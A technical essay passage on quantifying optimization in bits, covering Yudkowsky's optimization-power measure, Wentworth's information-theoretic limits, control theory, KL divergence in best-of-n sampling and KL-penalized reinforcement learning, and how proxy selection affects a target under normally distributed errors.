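Other critics objected that the measure doesn't account for how the optimizer reached its result. It doesn't count attempts, so an exhaustive search gets the highest possible score. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a reader compared two tasks. In the first, a program receives x and z and must find the y for which x + y = z. In the second, it receives a logical formula and must find values for the variables that make it true, which no known method can always do quickly. If each task has one solution among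 2³⁰ candidates, both solutions score 30 bits, even though the first takes only a subtraction.

Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. If someone is going to destroy the machine in a year, exhaustive search will probably achieve nothing by then and so get a low score. Yudkowsky regarded effort as a separate and more complicated quantity, because a problem that is hard for one kind of mind can be trivial for another. A later commenter proposed calling the effect on the world "power" and the work of the search "effort" or "pressure". AI researchers rarely distinguish the two. When they report optimization pressure in bits, they usually mean how far a model's outputs have moved, which can be the same after a short, efficient training run and a long, wasteful one.

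The measure also doesn't reflect the size of a gain. The second best of three equally likely outcomes counts as log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. Altair doesn't consider this a defect, because he sees optimization as just movement up a ranking. Only an agent that has to choose between gambles needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, for example when it weighs a 70% chance of something good against a 60% chance of something better.

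Finally, more bits of optimization may add little value where good outcomes are common. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a problem in which solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of these, and a hundred more bits can add no more than 0.01. Another reader thought the measure was right about such cases, since the problem leaves almost nothing to gain. That defense seems fair, but it means that converting bits into an amount of target value requires knowing how that value is distributed at baseline.

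### Why shorter descriptions don't provide a scale

To include the size of gains, a measure needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the optimizer prefers the gamble with the higher average. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to bits through data compression. An efficient code uses short strings for likely outcomes and long strings for unlikely ones, so an outcome with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. Wentworth chooses the code for an imaginary world in which good outcomes are likely. If someone wants a house, the code gives a shorter string to a world with the house than to one with a pile of lumber in the same spot, so building the house shortens the description.

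In the imaginary world, the probability of outcome x is 2^(αu(x))/Z, where u(x) is its utility, α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of its description is then

log₂ Z − α·u(x).

Since Z is the same for every outcome, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. The expected length is the entropy of the actual outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, plus their KL divergence from the imaginary world. Wentworth interprets this to mean that every utility maximizer tries to make the world look like a particular model.

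The number of bits saved depends on α. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, then with α = 1 their descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so going from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits. With α = 2, the descriptions take 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and the same improvement saves 4 bits.

The optimizer's preferences don't determine α. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choices as utilities of 0, 10 and 20, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Wentworth himself mentions that α can be chosen freely. MacDermott concludes that these "bits" are only relabeled units of utility.

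### Requirements that cannot all be met

MacDermott first tried to repair Yudkowsky's measure by weighting each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst one. The score then depended on how bad the worst outcome was, even if that outcome could never happen. In August 2023, he and a co-author took a more systematic approach. They considered any score that depends on a baseline distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and a utility function, and they listed six formal requirements:

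- Small changes in any of the three inputs change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its baseline level.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

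They added an informal seventh: the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should tell us something that expected utility doesn't.

The sixth requirement causes the trouble. If scores average in this way, then each outcome must have a score of its own, and an action's score is the average over the outcomes it leads to. By the fifth requirement, these outcome scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two sets of numbers can do so only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The fourth requirement fixes the shift, which leaves

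score = c × (expected utility with the action − expected utility at baseline),

where c is positive and may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. So the six formal requirements don't contradict one another. They conflict with the seventh, because the only measures that satisfy them are expected utility in different units. One natural unit is the standard deviation of utility at baseline, provided there is some variation. That is a perfectly good way to report a gain, but it isn't a count of bits.

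The proof does not rule out that a cleverly chosen c could work, and MacDermott and his co-author called their result "moderately strong evidence" rather than a complete refutation.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the sixth requirement but not the fifth. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is 2, below the baseline of 2.33.

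Scott Garrabrant, who co-authored the classification of Goodhart's law into four types, suggested giving up the sixth requirement instead. His method starts with a neutral measure of how much an action disturbs the world. MacDermott and his co-author used KL divergence for this. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved at least the same expected utility. If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the score's magnitude is the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline level.

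In the example, always producing the middle outcome raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3. The smallest change that reaches 3 moves the three probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a disturbance of 0.14 bits. The action scores only those 0.14 bits, because the rest of its effect on the distribution wasn't needed to reach 3. The gamble between best and worst now scores about −0.02 bits, so the measure ranks the two actions correctly.

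This proposal awkwardly averages the logarithms over the baseline distribution instead of the optimized one, which reverses the order used in the first section. An action that always achieves the best outcome therefore gets an infinite score, because it rules out outcomes that the baseline allows. With the usual order, it would get log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

### Bits can only be lost over a distance

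An optimizer's target is usually something it affects only indirectly. For example, a model produces text that influences a reader's decision. Wentworth proved that the KL divergence between the optimized world and the baseline cannot grow along such a chain, so the distant outcome has at most as many bits as the optimizer's direct outputs. This is the data processing inequality, which is also why a phenotype cannot contain more information than the genotype it develops from.

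Wentworth's proof applies the chain rule from the previous section to each link in turn. A link responds to any given input the same way with and without the optimizer, so it can shrink the difference between the two worlds but not enlarge it.

To illustrate the limit, Wentworth imagined a player who wants something absurd to happen in an online game, such as every character falling over dead at once. The game accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second and the player has an hour, for a total of 36 million bits. Even perfect play therefore can't bring about an event whose probability under random inputs is below 1 in 2^36,000,000. A reader pointed out that this limit depends on using random key presses as the baseline. If the baseline is a player who presses nothing, any key press counts as infinitely many bits of optimization, and the theorem sets no limit.

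The theorem allows a few bits of optimization to have large consequences. Another reader described someone who starts a superintelligent AI that transforms the world by sending a few lines of code to a server. Random typing would produce those lines with a small but not astronomically small probability, so the number of bits is modest. Wentworth agreed, but added that the sender would need more bits to also choose the AI's goal.

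A commenter found that Wentworth had left out an assumption. His diagram had arrows from later layers back to earlier ones, and the proof may fail when such arrows exist. The proof works if everything in each layer comes causally after everything in the layer before. For example, suppose an optimizer turns a fair coin to heads, which is 1 bit, and a distant lamp copies the coin, so it also shows 1 bit. A clock unaffected by either shows 0 bits. If someone lists the layers as coin, clock, lamp, the count appears to go from 1 to 0 and back to 1.

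With the right assumptions, the theorem applies to proxies too. A model's outputs affect the value of the target, so a limit on the bits in the outputs also limits how far the distribution of that value can move, for better or worse. But even a small change in probabilities can change the average value a lot if some outcomes are extreme.

### What one bit of observation can unlock

An optimizer can often do more if it first observes its surroundings. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits allows at most k additional bits of steering. He measured steering by giving the optimizer a random goal and asking how many bits about that goal an onlooker could learn from the outcome alone. This is the capacity of a noisy communication channel, where the goal is the message and the world is the channel.

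The conjecture holds in the simplest example. A coin shows 0 or 1, the optimizer picks 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. An optimizer that can't see the coin can't change the odds, so it has 0 bits of steering. If it can see the coin, it can produce either outcome, so it gets 1 bit of steering from 1 bit of observation.

But Wentworth showed that the conjecture is false in general, using a counterexample he developed from readers' suggestions. A device accepts a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. If the password is right, the device outputs the message; otherwise it outputs all zeros. An optimizer that doesn't know the password guesses it correctly with probability 1/2⁵⁰, so its steering is about 1,000,000/2⁵⁰, or roughly one billionth of a bit. If it first observes the 50 bits of the password, it can choose all million bits of the output.

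Even one observed bit can nearly double the total. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the device accepts only messages ending in 0 or only messages ending in 1. Someone who sees the coin can use every bit of the message except the last, while someone who doesn't will lose half of the messages. Wentworth suspected, but didn't prove, that each observed bit can at most about double the total, since an optimizer that can't observe k bits can still guess them and be right once in 2^k times. The exact limit must be slightly higher, because in the first example one observation increased the steering from 0 bits to 1.

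Some readers found the password device artificial. Others replied that real knowledge often works this way. For example, knowing which catalyst to use for ammonia takes few bits and lets people make enormous amounts of fertilizer and explosives.

Control theory has a result that looks, at first, like the conjecture Wentworth refuted. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that each bit a controller observes about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than would be possible without observation. If X is the system's initial state and C the controller's action,

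ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C).

ΔH is the reduction in entropy, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing the state. I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and action, which is the number of bits we learn about one by observing the other.

Their main example is a controller that can either flip a bit or leave it alone. If the bit is random and the controller can't see it, neither action makes the bit more predictable. A controller that sees the bit can always set it to 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it observes 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy, the maximum the theorem allows.

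The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind ones, one for each action. In the cases where it chooses a given action, the action is fixed, so the controller can't reduce entropy by more than ΔH_blind. Averaged over all actions, the remaining entropy is at least H(X|C) − ΔH_blind, where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the initial state once the action is known. Subtracting this from the initial entropy H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

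How can this be true if a 50-bit password is worth a million bits? Part of the answer is that Touchette and Lloyd measure how predictable the outcome becomes, while Wentworth measures how freely the optimizer can choose it. More importantly, as Touchette and Lloyd state explicitly in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), ΔH_blind is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one.

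Suppose that entering the right password erases a million random bits of memory. A controller that reads the password removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind one in the same situation removes almost none. In the theorem, however, the blind controller may start from a different distribution, in which the password is always the one it enters. ΔH_blind is then a million bits, and the upper bound for the controller that reads the password is a million and fifty. If both controllers had to start from the same distribution, the inequality would be false.

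The theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer from a result how much a controller must have observed. Alfred Harwood and a co-author illustrate this with a guessing game. A computer picks a random five-bit string, and the player tries to guess it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The best blind strategy lowers the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first four bits lowers it to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. ΔH_blind is 1 bit in this game, so the theorem shows that the player must have observed at least 1.17 bits. The player actually observed 4 bits, so the inference is valid but weak.

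In a chaotic system, a controller may need observations just to keep the system's entropy from rising. If every available action adds at least λ bits of entropy per step, the controller must measure at least λ bits per step to offset the increase, much as a population needs continued selection to offset mutation.

A controller that always produces the same disaster reduces entropy to zero, so low entropy doesn't imply a good outcome. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions. For expected utility, though, the comparison with the best blind controller is trivial. Some combination of starting state and action gives the largest possible rise in utility, and a blind controller that may choose its starting distribution can always start in that state and take that action. Observation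 can't improve on this, so the size of a utility gain doesn't indicate how much the controller observed.

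## Counting the bits applied in AI sampling and training

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so the starting model serves as the baseline distribution, which is hard to construct for a drive to the airport. AI researchers can calculate the KL divergence from this baseline with a formula for best-of-n sampling, but they have to estimate it from samples for reinforcement learning.

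### The best of n answers

Each answer the model could write in reply to a prompt has a rank t between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), equal to the share of the baseline with a lower proxy score. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n random answers ranks below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. The derivative, n·tⁿ⁻¹, is the probability density of the best answer's rank.

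Since the baseline density is 1 everywhere, n·tⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer with rank t. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the selected answers. For the best of n, ln t averages −1/n, so

D = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

| n | KL divergence in nats | In bits | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 2 |
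| 16 | 1.84 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.4 | 15.9 |

The result is below log₂ n because best-of-n selects less strictly than keeping only the top 1/n of answers. Keeping the top 1/n makes each of those answers n times as likely as before. Under best-of-n, only the very highest answer becomes n times as likely, while an answer at the lower edge of the top 1/n becomes about n/e times as likely (e ≈ 2.718). For large n, the winner comes from below that edge 37% of the time. As n grows, the gap between the result and log₂ n approaches 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

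Each additional bit requires about twice as many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* therefore describes the method as suitable only for light optimization, since reaching the 10 nats typical of the company's reinforcement learning would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, but an answer with probability 10% covers a tenth of the rank scale. A rank determines the answer, but not the reverse, so by the data processing inequality the answers can't differ from the baseline by more bits than the ranks do.

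Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n can at most make the model output 1 every time, which is 1 bit however large n is, but the formula gives 4.6 bits for n = 64. The formula also overstates the bits when a grader only passes or fails answers. If a quarter of the baseline model's answers pass and ties are broken at random, best-of-n applies at most 2 bits, however many samples it draws.

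The formula is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long answers often meet this condition, but answers to multiple-choice questions never do. For cases in between, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the selected answer's probability under the starting model. In the two-output example with n = 4, the true value is 0.66 bits, while the formula gives 0.92 and the estimator gives 0.72.

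### Reinforcement learning with a price on divergence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If training maximized only the proxy score, the optimal model would give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect proxy.

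Developers often prevent it by subtracting a penalty for leaving the baseline. With Q for the starting model and P for the trained one, training then maximizes

(average of U under P) − β · D(P‖Q).

The number β is the price of one nat, in units of proxy score. The best possible P is

P\*(x) = Q(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving this equation for U gives U = β ln(P\*/Q) + β ln Z. Inserting that into the objective cancels Q, and what remains is

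β ln Z − β · D(P‖P\*).

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when P equals P\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence.

The three-answer example from the first section shows the effect of different penalties. The proxy scores were 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

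| β | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% | 1.3 bits |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.6 bits |

Unlike truncation, reweighting never removes an answer while β is above zero. It also raises C's probability only slowly, because C's score advantage is small and its baseline probability is low.

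Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and some developers set β to zero and stop early. In those cases, developers can't use the formula to calculate how far the model has moved, so they have to measure it.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are too many possible texts to sum over, so the KL divergence is usually estimated by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. This estimate is right on average but noisy. For the coin that selection moved from 50% to 75% heads, each head contributes +0.58 bits and each tail −1 bit. Four flips with two tails give an estimate of −0.21 bits, although the true value is 0.19 and a KL divergence can't be negative.

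*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several remedies. A popular one, by the AI researcher John Schulman, works in nats and adds Q/P − 1 to each term. The added amount averages zero, so it doesn't bias the result, and it makes every term positive or zero. A head now contributes 0.07 nats and a tail 0.31. But Q/P is very large if the trained model writes something that it now almost never writes and the starting model wrote often, and Amini and colleagues found that the variance can be unbounded.

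To write each token (a word or part of a word), a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Their own method uses these probabilities to calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, then adds up the results. Chance still affects which answers the model writes, but no longer the contribution of each position. The estimate can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. In a test with GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, their method was the most stable of those compared.

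By the chain rule, the divergence per answer is the sum of the divergence over all its tokens. Some training logs show the average per token instead. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats for an answer of 1,000 tokens, as much as best-of-60,000. If training also doubles the length of the answers at the same average per token, the total doubles. Best-of-n figures are always per answer, so the per-token divergence has to be summed over the answer before it can be compared with them.

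An average per token also doesn't show where the change occurred. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained with three common algorithms and found that only a small fraction of token positions carried the useful signal. An average of 0.01 nats could mean that ten positions in a thousand changed by one nat each and the rest didn't change.

### One generation of selection

The optimum of KL-penalized training is also the result of a single generation of natural selection. Imagine a very large asexual population without mutation. Genotype x makes up a share Q(x) of the population and leaves exp(U(x)/β) offspring on average. Its share in the next generation is

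Q(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is now the average number of offspring in the population. This is P\*. The relative fitness of genotype x is w = exp(U(x)/β)/Z, which equals P\*(x)/Q(x). Inserting it into the cost of selection defined by Hledík and colleagues gives

C = Σ Q(x) · w · log₂ w = Σ P\*(x) · log₂ [P\*(x)/Q(x)] = D(P\*‖Q).

So the cost of selection is the KL divergence that an AI researcher would report for the trained model. It is 0.3 bits in the three-answer example with β = 0.1. For weak selection, it is about Var(U)/(2β² ln 2) bits, where Var(U) is the variance of the proxy scores under the baseline. If all answers have the same score, this variance is zero and there is nothing to select on, as with organisms of identical fitness.

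| Population genetics | AI sampling and training |
|---|---|
| Neutral population | Starting model |
| Genotype | Answer |
| Logarithm of fitness | Proxy score divided by β |
| Variation in fitness | Spread of rewards among answers |
| Cost of selection | KL divergence of one reweighting |
| Population size | Number of samples |
| Genetic drift | Sampling noise |

Hledík and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, evolution increases free fitness, which is average log-fitness minus a penalty for divergence from the neutral distribution. KL-penalized training maximizes the same kind of difference.

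The comparison also explains the missing 1.44 bits of best-of-n. If only the best individual in a population of 64 reproduces, selection amounts to log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Best-of-64 applies only 4.6 bits, because its bits are measured relative to everything the model could have written rather than the 64 answers it did write. The other 1.4 bits concern the guarantee that the 63 losing answers score lower than the winner, and they are lost when those answers are discarded.

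Summing the KL divergences between successive generations, or between successive training updates, can understate the total divergence from the start as well as overstate it. Two generations with the same fitness values multiply each share by exp(U/β) twice, which is equivalent to halving β. If the scores are normally distributed, T generations shift the average score T times as far as one generation does, but the KL divergence from the start is T² times as large because it grows with the square of the shift. A hundred steps of 0.001 nats sum to 0.1 nats, yet they can carry a model 10 nats from its baseline. This is consistent with the limit on evolution, which multiplies the summed divergences by the population size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports roughly this quadratic growth in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

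### Gradients, mutation and the starting model

In a large population, selection always makes a fitter genotype gain on a less fit one. Gradient training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the best answer has probability 10% and a score of 1, a slightly worse answer has 20% and a score of 0.9, and all others score 0. The average score is 0.28. Under selection, each answer's probability grows in percentage terms in proportion to its advantage over the average, which is 0.72 for the best answer and 0.62 for the slightly worse one, so the best one catches up. In the simplest kind of gradient training, with one adjustable number per answer, each advantage is also multiplied by the answer's current probability. The updates are then proportional to 0.072 and 0.124, so the worse answer extends its lead.

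*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this can continue for a long time while the average reward rises at every step. The best answer has to regain the lost probability later. In a real network, answers share weights, so making one more likely also changes the probability of many others that the grader never scored.

Training also has no counterpart to a fixed mutation process. Mutation keeps eroding a population's gains, whereas a model's weights stay the same once training ends. The variants in training come from the model's own sampling, so they change as the model does, and a model that has become repetitive produces few of them.

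The difference in baselines probably matters most for interpreting the numbers. A neutral genome contains no information about fitness. A starting model has already learned from trillions of words, and it may have a one-in-four chance of solving a problem that random text would never solve. Making it succeed every time then takes 2 bits, although the model learned almost everything it needed to find the solution before the count began.

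### Information received and distance moved

How much a model has learned from its rewards and how far it has moved from its starting point are different quantities. Both are measured in bits, and people easily confuse them.

In September 2025, Schulman argued in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* that reinforcement learning on language models takes in only about one bit per episode, an episode being one complete attempt at a task. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make an answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Each update is a product:

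update = (direction that makes this answer more likely) × (advantage).

Each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage, which is how far the answer's score was above or below average. The direction has as many components as the model has weights, but it depends only on the model and the answer, not on what the grader prefers. By the data processing inequality, the update can't contain more information about the grader's preferences than the advantage does. With pass-or-fail grading, that is at most 1 bit, when half the attempts pass. At a pass rate of 1%, it is 0.08 bits, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing.

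One Thinking Machines experiment used 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per grade. The limit is lower if each problem has a single correct result, because the grades can then show only which of the proposed results is right, or that none is. That takes at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits per problem. To test whether training a few weights is enough to learn so little information, Thinking Machines used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The smallest version, with 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, learned as well as full training did.

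This limit resembles the old limit of about one bit per generation in evolution, because surviving or dying is also a pass-or-fail grade. But it applies to each episode, and a training step can include many episodes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each at every step, so each step could supply up to 512 bits, and the whole run up to 5.3 million. The evolutionary limit restricts how far selection can move a population from the neutral distribution, while Schulman's restricts only how much information the model gets about the grader.

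A small amount of information can specify a large change in a model's behavior. Suppose a model answers English questions in French once in a million times, and a developer wants French every time. Specifying which of the two languages to use takes 1 bit, but the resulting change in behavior is about 20 bits per answer.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems while changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached only 83%. The rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes through the data), of which the model retained only a tiny part. Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have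 seen similar problems before, which would make the necessary change smaller.

The proposed explanation is that rewards help the model identify which features of an answer matter. Over many attempts, features that raise the reward keep occurring with it, while the effects of other features cancel out. A written solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained on it has to learn the wording along with the method.

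Another measure is the number of bits needed to store an update to a network's weights. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this number with how far the update can be scaled down before it loses a tenth of its benefit. The two are closely related (R² = 0.95), and updates that still work after heavy shrinking take few bits to store. This suggests that the distance an update moves the weights is related to the information it contains, though a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behavior.

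*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the one-bit argument. It divides the one bit per attempt by the attempt's length in tokens. Predicting the next word of a text provides about 3 bits per token for most of training, while reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems and perhaps less than 1 per million on tasks that take a person hours. The essay predicts that models trained this way will become very good at the tasks they practice without improving much elsewhere. It also acknowledges that its bit rates are upper limits, that graded scores could supply more than one bit, and that some bits are worth far more than others.

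*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on that last concession. It argues that most of the bits in ordinary text are irrelevant to success at a given task, while every bit of reward is relevant. Its evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers, which provides information at every token, works less well than policy gradients. The essay accepts that reward provides few bits, and infers that reinforcement learning succeeds only when the starting model is already close to the desired behavior, since learning a language from scratch through reward would take far too many bits.

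The essay also assumes that the reward is exactly what the developer wants. If the reward is instead a proxy U, the few bits it provides select just as precisely for U, including its errors.

### Divergence without any gain on the proxy

If a grader checks only final results, training may take a model that opens its answers equally often with "I find" and "In my view" and make it always use "I find". This adds 1 bit of divergence without changing the score. Now suppose each 300-token answer has a baseline probability of about 1 in 2³⁰⁰, and training makes the model give the same answer every time, one with an average proxy score. The divergence is then about 300 bits, but the model's average proxy score is unchanged.

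The formula for P\* separates the bits that raise the proxy from those that don't. For any trained model P, choose β so that P\* has the same average proxy score as P. Then

D(P‖Q) = D(P\*‖Q) + D(P‖P\*).

The first term is the smallest divergence that can achieve this score, and the second is everything else that changed. For the model that repeats one average answer, P\* is the starting model, so the first term is zero and all 300 bits are in the second.

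Best-of-n sampling uses little more KL divergence than the minimum needed for a given gain in score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 samples averages 2.34 standard deviations above the baseline. The ideal reweighting would need 4.0 bits to reach that average, and best-of-64 uses 4.6. Reinforcement learning usually uses more divergence for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. They suggest using the proxy score instead, since both methods directly increase it.

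Part of the excess can come from chance. Biologists compare against a neutral population that also drifts, so drift adds nothing to their count. AI researchers compare the trained model with a fixed starting point, so random changes during training add to the measured distance. A closer counterpart to the neutral population would be a set of models trained the same way on randomly assigned scores.

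## What selection does to the target when errors are moderate

A count of bits measures how far selection has moved a distribution, but the effect on the target depends on the proxy's errors. The usual first assumption is that the target and the error are both normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Animal breeders have relied on this model for decades, so we can see from their records how well it works in practice.

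Suppose a university wants able students and admits applicants by test score. Among the applicants, ability averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 12. The test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 9, so scores have a standard deviation of 15 (because 12² + 9² = 15²). The correlation r between score and ability is 12/15, or 0.8.

### The target's gain

Measure the proxy U and the target V in standard deviations from their baseline averages. In the normal model,

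V = r·U + √(1 − r²)·ε,

where ε is normal noise unrelated to the score. Admission depends only on the score, so ε still averages zero among the admitted students, and their average ability is r times their average score. If the university keeps the top 1 in 2^b applicants,

expected gain in the target = r · i(b),

where i(b) is the average score of those it keeps. To calculate i(b), divide the height of the normal curve at the cutoff by the share kept. For 3 bits, the cutoff is 1.15 standard deviations above average and the height there is 0.206, so i(3) = 0.206/0.125, or about 1.65.

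| Selection | Average score of those kept, i(b) | Gain in the target (r = 0.8) | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 3 bits | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| 10 bits | 3.37 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| 20 bits | 4.96 | 3.97 | 0.24 |

At 3 bits, the admitted students average 124.7 on the test and 115.8 in ability. At 10 bits, they average 150.6 and 132.4. In both cases, 36% of the rise in scores is error (1 − r²). The gap between score and ability therefore doubles from 9 to 18 points, but their average ability also rises. This is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification.

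Each additional bit helps less than the one before. The share of a normal distribution above a cutoff z shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 2^(−b) gives

z ≈ √(2 ln 2 · b) ≈ 1.18 √b.

Most people above a high cutoff are only just above it, so i(b) grows at about the same rate as the cutoff. The approximation is somewhat too high (3.72 instead of 3.37 at 10 bits), but its relative error shrinks as b increases. Doubling the target's gain takes roughly four times as many bits, so a better proxy can replace many bits of selection. With r = 0.4, the university would need 10 bits to gain about as much ability as it gains from 3 bits with r = 0.8.

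This model has no turning point. As the university selects harder, the target keeps rising if r is positive and keeps falling if r is negative. The number of bits affects only the size of the change.

### Why the correlation fades

The last column of the table falls because selection leaves the university with students whose scores are all similar. Let k be the share of the proxy's variance that remains among them. Selecting on U doesn't affect ε, so the variance of V among those kept is r²k + 1 − r², and the covariance of U and V is rk. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

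r′ = r√k / √(1 − r² + r²k).

For the top eighth, k is 0.182, so r′ = 0.342/0.690, or about 0.49. At 10 bits, k is 0.068 and r′ is 0.33.

The standard deviation of scores shrinks from 15 points to 6.4 among the top eighth and to 3.9 among the top 1 in 1,024, but the standard deviation of ability among students with the same score stays at 7.2 points. A university that admitted students by this test and then studied only those students might therefore wrongly conclude that the test was nearly useless.

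### A limit for any kind of selection

Real selection is often not truncation, and real scores are only approximately normal. A more general result covers every way of moving a distribution, including reinforcement learning, provided that the score's tails under the baseline are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Statisticians call a score S with average μ sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the average of e^(λ(S−μ)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. For a normal score, σ is the standard deviation. If selection moves the baseline Q to a distribution P with a KL divergence of D nats, then

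|average of S under P − average of S under Q| ≤ σ√(2D).

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use the following argument as a step in a larger proof. For any quantity Y, the KL divergence is at least the average of Y under P minus the logarithm of the average of e^Y under Q. Let Y be λ(S − μ) and let Δ be the change in the average of S. Then

D ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/2.

The right-hand side is largest when λ = Δ/σ², where it equals Δ²/(2σ²). Solving for Δ gives the bound.

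Three bits can therefore move a score's average by at most 2.04σ. Truncating a normal distribution moves it by 1.65σ, while shifting the whole distribution without changing its shape reaches the limit.

The score S can be the proxy, the target or the error. Applying the bound to the error guarantees a minimum change in the target. Since V = U − X, the target gains at least the proxy's gain minus σ_X√(2D), where σ_X is the parameter for the error. In the admissions example, 3 bits can raise the average error by at most 9 × 2.04, or 18.4 points. The average score rose by 24.7 points, so ability must have risen by at least 6. At 10 bits the guaranteed gain is 17 points. These guaranteed gains are well below the actual gains of 15.8 and 32.4, but they would hold even if the errors depended on ability, as long as scores and errors kept the same normal distributions.

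Without any information about the error, the bound is the same in both directions, so three bits could lower or raise average ability by up to 24 points. The bound is also of little use for a pass-or-fail target. Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ of at most ½, which limits the change in its average to √(D/2). At 2 nats (2.9 bits) this limit reaches 1, which is already the most a success rate can change.

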